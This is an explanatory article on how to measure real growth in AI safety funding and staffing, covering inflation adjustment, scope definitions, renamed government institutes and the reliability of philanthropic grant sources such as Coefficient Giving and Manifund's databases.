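# Measuring real growth in AI safety funding and staffing

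## What real growth means and what counts as AI safety

AI safety is research and policy work that aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Its subjects range from software that treats some groups of people unfairly to the possibility that very capable future systems escape human control. Foundations, private donors, governments and AI companies pay for the work. Universities, non-profit organisations, state institutes and teams inside AI companies carry it out.

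AI safety can grow in three ways. Its purchasing power can rise, meaning that its money buys more researcher time, office space and computing. It can gain people and working organisations. It can also come to make up a larger share of all AI activity. The field can grow in one of these ways but not another, so a person who says it has grown and a person who says it is falling behind may both be right.

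### Three answers from one set of figures

Take an invented case. Yearly spending on AI safety rises from $100 million to $130 million over three years. Nominal growth, which is growth in money amounts as stated at the time with no price adjustment, comes to 30%. Over the same three years the prices of the things that safety organisations buy go up by 8%. Real growth is growth in what the money buys:

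real growth = (1 + nominal growth) / (1 + price growth) − 1

Here that gives 1.30 / 1.08 − 1, or about 20%. The price index behind the 8% is called the deflator, and the result depends on whether it measures consumer prices, researchers' pay or the cost of compute (processing time on the specialised chips that AI research uses).

Meanwhile investment in AI as a whole climbs from $10 billion to $16 billion, a rise of 60%. Relative growth sets the growth of safety work against the growth of some comparison quantity, the denominator:

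relative growth = (1 + safety growth) / (1 + denominator growth) − 1

Relative growth is 1.30 / 1.60 − 1, or about −19%. Safety spending's share of AI investment fell from 1% to 0.81%, even though real growth was well above zero.

Suppose the field's staff also grew from 400 to 440. That is a 10% increase, half the growth in purchasing power. Each researcher may now use more compute, or safety salaries may have risen faster than the deflator, in which case the 20% figure is too high. The funding figures alone aren't enough to tell which.

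Two mistakes are common with these formulas. The first is subtracting growth rates where the formula divides. The resulting error is small for prices (30 minus 8 gives 22%, against the correct 20%) but large for AI investment (30 minus 60 gives −30%, against the correct −19%). The second is dividing real growth in safety by nominal growth in investment. In the invented case, this gives 1.204 / 1.60 − 1, or −25%, because only the safety figure has been adjusted for inflation. Both figures need the same treatment, and if the same deflator applies to both, it cancels out, so the nominal figures are enough.

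The right measure of growth depends on what safety work is for. If safety mostly means testing each new AI system, the workload rises with the number and variety of systems, so a fall in safety's share is bad news. If it mostly means finding methods that anyone can reuse, a falling share matters less than how much research the field can fund. People who disagree about whether safety funding is keeping up often disagree first about what the work is for.

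### Money, people and yearly rates

The year in which a grant is counted depends on whether the count uses commitments, disbursements or expenditure. A commitment is money that a funder has formally agreed to give, often over several years. A disbursement is money the funder has paid out, and expenditure is money the recipient has spent. The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit, awarded a round of safety grants in 2015. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), an early survey of the field's budgets, assumed that recipients spent none of those grants in 2015, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later, so that its totals would reflect when the work happened. A count of commitments would put the whole sum in 2015, making funding appear to surge that year and then collapse. Either count is usable, but one year's commitments can't be meaningfully compared with another year's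 expenditure.

Regranting, the passing on of money received from another funder, can also distort totals because the same money may be counted more than once. The survey lists SAIRC, a research centre for AI strategy, as a project of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. SAIRC's money came from Elon Musk and the foundation Open Philanthropy through the Future of Life Institute. Adding up what the donors gave, what the Future of Life Institute granted and what the Oxford institute spent would count the same dollars three times.

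Staffing can be measured by headcount or by full-time equivalent (FTE). Headcount is the number of people who do any safety work, however few hours they give it. FTE measures working time, so two half-time researchers make one FTE. By the survey's rough estimate, Google DeepMind had between three and four FTE researchers on technical safety at the end of 2016, while OpenAI and Google Brain had 0.5 to 1.5. The unit matters when numbers are this small, because a company that asks ten engineers to spend a tenth of their time on safety adds ten to the headcount but only one to the FTE figure.

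Even with clean data, spending can rise while the number of researchers stays the same. Several researchers moved in those years from the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit in California, to DeepMind and OpenAI. The survey put the cost of a company researcher at about $300,000 a year with overheads and compute, and estimated that a lightly funded non-profit researcher who took such a job would cost roughly ten times as much as before. An ordinary deflator won't remove this increase, because general inflation doesn't cause it. A footnote in the survey allows that a researcher might be ten times as valuable inside DeepMind, in which case the extra spending did buy something, but nobody has a good way to check.

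A rise in the number of organisations is weak evidence of added capacity, because spending may grow much more slowly. In 2014 nearly all the work happened at the Oxford and California institutes, which together spent $1.75 million. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had explicit safety programmes, with total spending of perhaps $6.6 million. The number of organisations had risen about twenty-five-fold but spending less than fourfold, so the average budget fell from almost $900,000 to around $130,000.

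Comparisons over periods of different length need a yearly rate. Annualised growth is the steady yearly rate that would carry the first figure to the last:

annualised growth = (end value / start value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* gives totals of $1.75 million for 2014, $3.28 million for 2015 and $6.56 million for 2016. The total grew 275% over the two years. Because growth compounds, the annualised rate comes from the square root of 3.75, about 1.94, and is 94% rather than half of 275%. These are nominal figures on a tiny base, where one round of grants and a few hires are enough to double the total. The 94% leaves out the survey's forecast of $10.5 million for 2017, because growth rates shouldn't include forecasts. Including it would lower the annualised rate to 82% over three years, but the survey describes its 2017 data as a very loose guess.

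### The scope ladder

These sums mean little without a scope, the rule for which work, grants and people count as AI safety. The definitions in use run from narrow to broad, and each includes everything in the one before it.

| Scope | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Narrow | Work on catastrophic risk from advanced AI, such as loss of human control |
| Middle | All alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance work, whatever the motive |
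| Broad | The above plus fairness, privacy and robustness |

Alignment is the attempt to make a system pursue the goals its makers intend. Interpretability research studies what goes on inside a trained model. Evaluation tests models for dangerous abilities or behaviour, and governance covers the rules and institutions around them. Robustness means dependable performance on unusual or hostile inputs.

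The 2017 survey used a narrow definition of AI safety. It included the budgets of organisations explicitly working to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence, and excluded near-term AI policy and mainstream computer science on verification and control. It left out mainstream work partly because the relevance of that work is harder to judge and its budget data are harder to get. These are fair reasons, but they mean that the availability of data helped determine what counted as AI safety.

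Each definition has a weakness. A narrow count depends on researchers' motives, which they don't always state and which funders may interpret differently. A broad count is easier to assemble from keywords, but it can include so much work on fairness or privacy that the total doubles while work on catastrophic risk doesn't grow. The middle definition is a compromise, but it leaves many borderline cases. For example, people will disagree about whether a tool that explains a bank's credit decisions counts as interpretability research in the relevant sense. Published sources also draw the line in different places. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research papers, has its own definition of safety research, as do the best-known staff counts of 2022 and 2025.

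An organisation's work can also span more than one rung. For organisations that worked only partly on safety, the 2017 survey estimated the proportion of safety work from their projects. This takes judgement, but the alternatives are to count all of a large laboratory's work or none of it.

### How labels drift

If a report uses names to define its scope, what it covers will change as those names change, even if nobody edits the definition. Institutions' names changed a great deal in 2025 and 2026.

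In February 2025 Britain's AI Safety Institute, the state body that tests advanced models, became the AI Security Institute. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, and also quoted the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, as promising that its work "won't change". Ten days later Kyle (2025) told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had, and that other parts of his department dealt with bias. But Meyer (2025), a journalist at Fortune, recalled that the original institute had focused partly on societal risks such as misinformation and bias.

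The disagreement hardly matters for a narrow count, because Kyle (2025), in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, still included risks that come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. It does matter for a broad count, since on Meyer's account some work on bias may have dropped out of the institute's budget. The renamed institute also gained a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office on problems such as fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. This work is worthwhile but falls outside the narrow count, so anyone who copies the institute's whole budget into a narrow series will record its cost as growth in work on catastrophic risk.

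The American institute changed more on paper when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* assigns it evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical risks, which any sensible count of safety work should include. It also assigns the center to assess the state of international AI competition and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, tasks that don't count as AI safety under any definition.

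Yet the safety institute's earlier work continued under CAISI. Its taskforce on national security testing kept expanding and had participants from more than ten agencies by May 2026, according to an update on *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the standards agency that houses the center. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, from the news site Transformer, reports that two people familiar with the center said much the same about its model testing. That sourcing is thin, but it agrees with NIST's account. Anyone who dropped the center from a count in 2025 because its name no longer included "safety" would therefore record a fall that did not happen, though including its full budget would count trade diplomacy as safety work.

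The name has since changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). NIST's AI Safety Consortium, a forum of about 280 companies, universities and other bodies, has become the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* lists six task groups, including one on bias and limitations of generative tools and one on chemical and biological security. The consortium's work therefore spans most of the ladder, even though its name no longer includes "safety". Britain's partners in Australia and Canada are still called AI Safety Institutes, but Britain and Canada have renewed the "Science of AI Safety" partnership they announced in 2024 as a security partnership, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed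 AI security partnership*.

Changes in government terminology also make keyword searches less reliable. An executive order of September 2026 tells US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" where they used to write "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The order for now defines the new term as the same technologies that the statutory definition of AI already covers, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Existing contracts and grants need not change their wording, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*, so a search of federal grants for "AI safety" will still find old awards but may miss new ones. Searching for "superintelligence" would not solve the problem. Researchers use the word for a hypothetical AI far beyond human ability, which made it a fairly good marker of narrow-scope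 work, but in federal documents it now covers everything from chatbots to logistics software.

The use of a technique can also change over time. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's outputs and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then learns to produce outputs that the second predicts people will prefer. Safety researchers helped develop RLHF in the 2010s to convey goals that nobody could write down as a formula. AI companies now use it routinely to make chatbots helpful and polite.

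Measured growth depends on how a count treats reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Including RLHF at the first date but not the second makes measured growth too low. Including it at both dates adds a good deal of ordinary product development to the later total and makes growth look very large. It is more defensible to count by purpose, which includes RLHF research that aims to reduce a risk within the chosen scope and excludes routine use of the method in products. Purpose is harder to observe than a keyword, so a second total that includes all RLHF work is also useful.

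### One scope at both dates

Growth should therefore be measured with the same scope at both dates, with results for a second scope reported as a check. Another invented example shows why this matters.

| Scope | Year 1 | Year 6 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $50 million | $80 million | 60% |
| Middle | $90 million | $160 million | 78% |
| Broad | $200 million | $300 million | 50% |

Every row is a legitimate answer. But suppose the year 1 figure comes from an old survey with a narrow scope and the year 6 figure from a newer one with a middle scope. Funding would then appear to grow from $50 million to $160 million, or 220%, which is almost three times the highest true growth figure. This error is easy to make, even with honest figures and correct arithmetic, because published totals for AI safety come from different people with different purposes.

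The second scope also helps show where growth occurred. The difference between the middle row and the narrow row is alignment, interpretability, evaluation and governance work with no special link to catastrophic risk. This work doubled from $40 million to $80 million, while narrow work grew by 60%. The doubling might be new research or old research under a fashionable heading, and checking a sample of the grants would show which. If the two rows had grown at about the same rate, the exact border between them would hardly affect the result.

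Fixing a scope means writing down decisions before collecting any figures, including whether to include criminal misuse, how to treat RLHF, and what proportion of a mixed organisation to count. An institution that changes its name needs a single entry covering all its names. Counting anyone who calls their work AI safety, as the 2017 survey partly did, is tolerable for a snapshot, but over ten years the count would also reflect changes in the phrase's popularity.

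### Splicing two series

Often no single source covers both dates. Splicing joins two series with different coverage by scaling them to match in a year they share. Suppose an older series includes 20 funders, with totals of $60 million for 2020 and $100 million for 2022. A newer series has the same scope but includes 35 funders, with totals of $125 million for 2022 and $200 million for 2025.

Comparing the first figure with the last gives growth of 233%, but part of that comes from counting 15 extra funders. Both series cover 2022, and the newer one's figure for that year is 1.25 times the older one's. Multiplying the older series by 1.25 raises the 2020 figure to $75 million. Growth from $75 million to $200 million is 167%, or about 22% a year.

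That answer assumes that giving by the 15 extra funders grew between 2020 and 2022 at the same rate as giving by the original 20. If all 15 started giving only after 2020, the true total for 2020 was $60 million and the naive 233% was right. If instead they gave a steady $25 million a year throughout, the total for 2020 was $85 million and growth was 135%. The founding dates of the extra funders will usually show which case is nearer the truth, and where they don't, the result should be given as a range.

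Splicing corrects for a change in how many funders or organisations a series covers, but not for a change in the kinds of work it counts, because work on fairness and work on catastrophic risk needn't grow at the same rate. It also needs a year of figures on both the old and the new basis. Under the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, Britain's AI Security Institute moves from the science department to the Cabinet Office. A transfer like that can break a budget series unless one of the departments publishes those figures.

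Without an overlap, there are two fallbacks. A matched sample includes only organisations or funders that appear at both dates, so it compares like with like but leaves out newcomers and groups that closed. Back-projection estimates an organisation's past size from its present size and founding date. For example, a group that opened four years ago and now has 20 people might be estimated to have had ten people two years ago, assuming linear growth. Groups that closed in the meantime have no present size to project from, so this method underestimates the field's past size and overestimates its growth.

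## Sources on philanthropic grants and how reliable they are

Most published figures on AI safety funding concern philanthropy, and one funder dominates them. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a US grantmaker that mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a regularly updated digest of the field's grantmakers from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public. It attributes 72% of 2025 giving to Coefficient, so a large error in Coefficient's figure would substantially distort the total for the field.

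Figures for Coefficient's AI safety giving vary widely. The 2024 total is $63.6 million in one source and $168 million in another, and the 2025 totals are $324 million, $351 million and $409 million. The totals differ because the sources cover different grants and their compilers checked the data on different dates.

### What funders announce and what they publish

A funder's own statement is usually the quickest source. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), a September post by Coefficient Giving's head of grantmaking in those two areas, gives the funder's yearly totals. Coefficient committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and supporting the organisations that bring them into the field). It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone.

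These totals can include grants that nobody outside Coefficient knows about, and the staff who compiled them could apply one definition to every year. But the totals come without a list of grants, so outsiders can't check them. The post also invites founders and job applicants to come forward, so its author has some reason to show fast growth. This is a reason to compare the totals with published grants, though it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

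Statements about future giving are much weaker evidence. The Navigation Fund, the foundation of the entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, once announced $20 million a year for AI safety. Manifund found that the money seems not to have materialised and that the foundation's website no longer gives the figure. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made small grants to individuals and new projects, planned to spend $8.4 million in 2024 but gave about $5.4 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn has financed since 2019, expected to distribute between $14 million and $28 million in its main round of 2026 but recommended $63 million.

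Grant databases are slower, but anyone can check them. A typical entry gives the recipient, the amount, the date and the programme that made the grant. Coefficient Giving says in *Our Process for Publishing Grants* that it publishes the vast majority of its grants, typically within a few months. It sometimes waits for the recipient to announce the grant first. It also combines some similar grants into one entry, so the number of entries can understate the number of grants.

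Open Philanthropy leaves a few grants out of its database. Under an older version of its policy, *Our process for publishing grant pages*, its reasons for withholding a grant included privacy, danger to recipients in countries with hostile governments, and the risk of helping a recipient's political opponents. Campaigns over AI law have many opponents, so the database may well miss more policy work than technical research.

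Because grants are published late, the most recent year's total looks too small. When Open Philanthropy was still publishing its 2021 grants, most of the missing ones were from the end of the year. In 2026 the effect is big enough to reverse the trend in the data. In the autumn, Manifund counted $409.3 million for 2025 and $286.9 million so far for 2026 from the two Coefficient funds it treats as AI safety. That is a 30% drop, in a year when Coefficient expects giving to almost triple.

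Coefficient Giving has announced three grants that Manifund could not find in the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical non-profit; and $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman to set up an institute. Adding them brings the 2026 figure to about $527 million, which is 29% above 2025 rather than below it.

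Totals for older years also change. The 2025 total for one of the two funds fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million in the second half of September 2026, apparently because Coefficient had re-dated or reclassified some grants. Figures quoted from the database therefore need a download date.

Gaps in grant data distort a growth rate more when they vary from year to year. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants since 2017, while the same organisation's payout chart includes 823, with a total $4.9 million higher. The two sources match to the dollar for 2025. Most of the missing grants must therefore belong to earlier years, so comparing 2025 with those years in the database would understate how far the fund's giving fell.

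### Tax returns

US tax returns can be used to check grants even when funders choose not to publish them. Most larger non-profits file a Form 990 every year, and private foundations file a variant, Form 990-PF, which lists their grants. Candid, a non-profit that processes about three million grants a year, collects these returns along with data from funders, websites and the news. Candid's *Grants data fact sheet* describes the limits of the combined data.

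The worst of them is delay. Returns take between six months and two years to reach Candid after filing, and US data is complete roughly two years after the end of the year it covers, so the record for 2024 will be complete around the end of 2026 and the record for 2025 a year later. Researchers can use tax returns to correct the history of AI safety funding, but they can't yet use them to check the surge that Coefficient reports for 2025 and 2026.

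Most amounts in Candid's data are disbursements. But when a funder reports to Candid directly, the figure may be the full authorised value of a grant, recorded entirely in the first year. A direct report always replaces the tax return, so a foundation that starts reporting directly could appear to have increased its giving sharply even if its payments had not changed.

AI safety grants are also hard to identify because tax returns describe grants in very few words. Candid assigns subjects using phrase matching and a machine-learning classifier. Its staff also review about 25,000 grants a year by hand, which is fewer than 1% of the grants but about 15% of the money. When a description is too vague to classify, Candid gives the grant its recipient's category. That works for a non-profit that works only on AI safety, but a vaguely described grant to a university's alignment group would probably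 be classified as education.

Candid's coverage of funders outside the United States is also poor, because it depends mainly on their voluntary reports. This used to matter little for AI safety, but the Swiss non-profit Macroscopic, the British and Swedish Astralis Foundation and the GTR AI Safety Fund in Berlin now expect to give roughly $210 million between them in 2026, according to Manifund's figures.

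Funder names can also be misleading, because a tax return identifies the body that paid. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, supplies much of the money that Coefficient distributes and keeps its own grant list. That list, *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, includes $1.7 million to the University of Maryland in October 2024 for a test of language models' cybersecurity skills. The list is useful for checking Coefficient's database, but adding the two together would count many grants twice.

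Form 990 has one advantage over every grant database: recipients file it as well, and their returns record what they actually spent.

### Two earlier estimates

Before 2026, anyone who wanted a total for the whole field had to compile it themselves. *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* compiled totals for 2014 to 2016 from websites, grant abstracts and conversations with researchers. Its forecast for 2017 omitted a research centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning and the Future of Life Institute's next round of grants. There were no public 2017 figures for the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation whose budget might have exceeded 10% of the field's spending. The survey estimates spending, so its totals can't be combined into one series with later totals that add up grants.

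A 2023 overview of AI safety funding took the second approach. Its author used code to analyze the grant databases of Open Philanthropy, SFF and other funds, and updated the figures in January 2025. The overview covers research to reduce risks from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow definition on the scope ladder. The author removed Open Philanthropy's grants to the Long-Term Future Fund to avoid double counting.

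The overview's total for 2024 is $111.2 million. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of that and SFF for $13.2 million. About $20 million comes from the US National Science Foundation and from an OpenAI grant programme, so a strictly philanthropic total would be nearer $91 million. (The overview's separate estimate of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams belongs with the other company figures.)

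One of the overview's readers had forecast that Open Philanthropy would give $80 million in 2024 and the Future of Life Institute $30 million. Both forecasts looked too high when the overview put the figures at $63.6 million and $5 million. Coefficient, formerly Open Philanthropy, then published its own 2024 figure of $168 million, more than double the reader's forecast. That forecast now looked too low, so the result of the check depended on which grant figure was used.

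SFF's figures show the risk of using the overview as the starting point for a growth rate. The overview lists $19.9 million for all of SFF's grants in 2024, including those outside AI safety. Manifund reports that the chart on SFF's website shows $41 million for 2024 and $35 million for 2025, a fall of 15%. Comparing the overview's 2024 figure with SFF's 2025 figure would instead give a rise of 76%.

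### The largest funder in five sources

Coefficient is the best test of these sources because it appears in nearly all of them.

| Year | Amount | Where it comes from | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $63.6 million | The 2023 overview | Narrow-scope grants visible by January 2025 |
| 2024 | $168 million | Coefficient Giving | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
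| 2025 | $324.3 million | Public database, one fund | Published grants of the Navigating Transformative AI Fund |
| 2025 | $351 million | Coefficient Giving | Same description as for 2024 |
| 2025 | $409.3 million | Manifund | The same fund plus the Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities Fund |
| 2026 | $286.9 million | Public database, both funds | Grants published by autumn |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion | Coefficient Giving | Forecast, same description as for 2024 |

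The funder's figure for 2024 is 2.6 times the overview's. Late publication must explain part of the difference, because many grants from the last months of 2024 can't have been online in January 2025. Scope probably explains another part. Open Philanthropy's old grant list puts a $390,155 grant for an AI fellowship at ITAM, a Mexican university, under capacity building for global catastrophic risks rather than under AI. A count of only the grants listed under AI misses programmes like this, which the funder would call fieldbuilding. Grants that Coefficient never published also explain some of the difference.

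Nobody outside Coefficient can say how much each of these contributes, but rerunning the overview's method on the 2024 grants now in the database would measure the effect of lateness. Every other choice would stay the same, so any increase would come from late entries.

The 2025 figures seem to agree much better, since the funder's $351 million is only 8% more than the database's $324.3 million, but some of that agreement is probably luck. Coefficient Giving's work on transformative AI includes governance and policy as well as technical research, but the description of the $351 million doesn't mention policy. If the $351 million excludes policy grants and the $324.3 million includes them, the database is missing more than $27 million of technical and fieldbuilding work. Coefficient Giving's *Navigating Transformative AI* page doesn't settle the matter, because it gives a count of more than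 570 grants but no dollar total.

Manifund's higher figure, $409.3 million, includes some work that isn't AI safety. It adds the whole $85.0 million of a second fund to the AI fund. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes this second fund as supporting work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. Some of the money trains people for AI safety, but some supports general research on catastrophes or the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The higher figure still omits grants that Coefficient hasn't published.

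Coefficient's own series rises from $168 million to $351 million, a factor of 2.1. Someone who starts from the overview's $63.6 million and ends with Coefficient's $351 million gets a factor of 5.5. That is the funder's real increase of 2.1 multiplied by 2.6, the ratio of Coefficient's figure to the overview's in the year they both cover, so the change of source contributes the larger factor.

The mistake persists over time. If Coefficient reaches $1 billion in 2026, its own series will have grown about sixfold in two years, and the mixed series will have grown almost sixteenfold.

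The funder's own series is the best available measure of growth between 2024 and 2025, because the funder describes both years in the same words and the figures don't depend on how quickly staff update a website. But the series counts commitments, which rose by a factor of 2.1, and yearly spending may not have risen as much.

The $1 billion figure for 2026 needs more care because Coefficient Giving has described it in two ways. In the September post, the figure covers AI safety alone. In a description of its team for job applicants, Coefficient expected to direct about $1 billion to AI and biosecurity together. Biosecurity had already received more than $150 million by September, so under the wider description AI would receive less than $850 million. The two descriptions may differ only because the one for job applicants is older. Manifund's profile of the funder gives the $1 billion as the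 amount for catastrophic risks in general, but its summary table lists the full amount under AI safety.

### A database compiled from many others

In August 2026 Manifund launched Trace, a free database that gathers grant records from more than 20 sources, including funders' websites, tax returns and disclosures by recipients. At launch it tracked $2.8 billion of AI safety funding across more than 4,500 grants. By 1 November, according to Manifund, it tracked $3.5 billion across more than 4,900 grants.

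Trace's totals are cumulative and go back almost 20 years. The $700 million increase includes both new giving and older giving that Trace had not previously found, and the headline total doesn't separate the two. To measure growth, a user has to download the records and add up the grants by date.

Trace saves a great deal of work, but it has the same gaps as its sources. When it launched, it relied on a copy of Coefficient's database from 25 August, before late entries had been added. Some of its oldest records come from the Donations List Website, whose creator, Vipul Naik, asked Manifund to caution users that nobody has fully vetted them. The series is therefore less reliable at both ends than in the middle, which is a problem for calculating a growth rate because the calculation compares the two ends.

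AI assigns most of the cause tags in Trace, and Manifund warns that they may be inaccurate. Trace also holds grants for animal welfare and other causes, so one wrong tag can move a large grant into or out of the AI safety total. Checking the 50 or so largest grants in each year would take an afternoon, rather than the weeks needed to check every tag, and would cover most of the money because single grants can now exceed $100 million.

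Where a funder doesn't report its giving, Trace contains a guess, marked as an estimate. For example, Trace lists $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026 for the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a pooled fund for urgent projects, but itemised grants make up only 9% of the fund's $47 million all-time total. Manifund, which produces Trace, also publishes a bulletin that gives a 2026 estimate of $40 million, based on private communications. Measured from Trace's 2025 figure, AISTOF's growth is 67% with Trace's 2026 estimate and 167% with the bulletin's. It is safer to leave such entries out of a growth rate and report them separately.

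Automated collection also introduces errors. A reader of *EA Grants Database*, a similar compilation, noticed that its smallest grants looked like data extraction errors, and the site's creator corrected them. Errors in tiny grants hardly affect a dollar total, but they can badly distort a count of grants or an average grant size.

### Why the bulletin's columns are not a growth rate

The bulletin comes closest to a current total for the field. Its November 2026 edition lists what each funder gave in 2025 and what it expects to give in 2026.

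| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected 2026, $ million | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Funder's forecast |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Target in hiring material, since removed |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | Funder's upper limit |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | 100 | Target in a job advertisement |
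| SFF | 35 | 64 | Published recommendations |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Expected size of first round |
| AISTOF | 15 | 40 | Private communications |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Manifund's estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Grants so far, scaled to a full year |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | No figure | 10 | Yearly share of a pledge over several years |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Grants so far, scaled to a full year |
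| Transformative AI Fund | 1.2 | 4 | Manifund's estimate |
| **Total** | **566** | **1,852** | |

The 2025 column consists mostly of money that funders have already granted, while the 2026 column consists mostly of plans, so the 3.3-fold increase in the total doesn't show that AI safety philanthropy more than tripled in a year. Only SFF, BlueDot and Manifund have 2026 entries based mainly on published grants or recommendations, and these add up to $83 million, less than 5% of the column.

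Some of the plans are very loose. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million of grants for "AI resilience", but by November it had not published a list of them. That programme also includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people, so even if the $250 million figure is accurate, it is too high for a narrow count of AI safety funding. Macroscopic's $100 million is the most it might give across all its causes, which include animal welfare.

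Five funders have no 2025 giving in the table. Without them, total giving by the other eight rises from $566 million to $1,436 million, a factor of 2.5. This is a fairer comparison of existing funders, but it leaves out real growth from new ones. The OpenAI Foundation and Lightcone Commons, a new service that advises donors through joint grant rounds, both began this work in 2026. Astralis, also one of the five, deployed more than $30 million in its first 18 months and is left out only because the bulletin has no 2025 figure for it. The factor of 3.3 isn't right for the field either, because it counts all of Astralis's expected giving as new.

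The rows also overlap. Coefficient funds BlueDot, and AISTOF makes some of its grants through Manifund. Manifund says this shouldn't change the overall picture much, which seems right for 2025, when Coefficient's row was much larger than the rest. The table also has omissions, though the known ones are small. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 grants, worth $7.1 million, appear in the bulletin's text but not in its table. The table also has no row for the fund behind Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026), which directed just over $1 million in those six months.

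Revisions between editions indicate how uncertain the plans are. In a mid-2026 edition, the expected 2026 figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, was $350 million. Manifund had doubled the six-month rise in a total on Longview's website, from $89 million to $266 million. The November edition instead uses a $200 million target from Longview's old hiring material. If the website total measured money moved, Longview had directed $177 million by June, and a $200 million total would leave only $23 million for the rest of the year. Longview now says only that 2026 will be substantially bigger than 2025.

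Other rows increased. SFF went from $30 million to $64 million, Lightcone Commons from $20 million to $45 million and BlueDot from $4 million to $11 million. Astralis and the GTR fund are new to the table. These increases roughly offset the cut to Longview, so the column adds up to about $1.8 billion in both editions. The matching totals don't show that the estimate was settling down, because the entries beneath them changed by a factor of two or more.

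### Grading the sources

The grades below apply to one task only, measuring yearly growth in philanthropic giving up to late 2026.

| Source | What it records | Delay | Likely error | Grade for growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funder's own totals for past years | Usually commitments | Months | Unclear scope; no list to check | Good, within one funder's series |
| Funder's forecasts | Plans | None | Large misses in both directions | Poor |
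| Funders' grant databases | Individual grants | Months, sometimes longer | Latest year too low; older entries change | Good for older years, poor for the latest |
| Form 990 data through Candid | Mostly disbursements | About two years | Vague subjects; little foreign giving | Good up to about 2023, unusable for 2025 and 2026 |
| Trace, from Manifund | Grants from many sources, plus guesses | Depends on the source | Wrong tags; growing coverage looks like growing funding | Fair, without the guesses and after checking large grants |
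| Manifund's bulletin | Past giving beside plans | Weeks | Mixed scopes; frequent revisions | Poor, though the best list of who gives |
| *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* | Estimated expenditure | Months | Rough company figures; tiny base | Fair for 2014 to 2016 |
| The 2023 overview | Published narrow-scope grants | Months | Final year far too low | Fair up to 2023, poor for 2024 |

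## Turning grant announcements into yearly spending

Even the most reliable of these sources, a funder's own totals for past years, mostly count commitments rather than spending. To find out what the field spends in a year, a researcher has to spread multi-year grants over their terms and remove money that was counted twice or never paid out.

### From assets to expenditure

Money for AI safety starts as part of a donor's assets. The donor may then make a pledge, which is a public promise to support a cause and need not name recipients or dates. The next stages are commitment, disbursement and expenditure, in that order.

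Assets, commitments and spending can grow at very different rates. Assets can double when a company's valuation does, and commitments can jump when a funder signs a few large agreements. Spending usually grows more slowly, because recipients have to hire people or rent computers before they can spend much.

The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, had very different totals at each stage in 2026. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes its asset figure from a tax filing that the New York Times obtained. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *OpenAI Awards $40.5 Million to a Wide Range of Nonprofits* (2025) reports the pledge, which is for health research and "AI resilience". Manifund takes the September figures from the trade publication Inside Philanthropy.

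| Stage | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | About $167 billion | End of 2025 |
| Pledge | $25 billion, no timetable | Late 2025 |
| Commitments announced | $815 million | September 2026 |
| Grant agreements approved | Over $750 million | September 2026 |
| Paid to recipients | Nearly $200 million | September 2026 |
| Spent by recipients | Unknown | |

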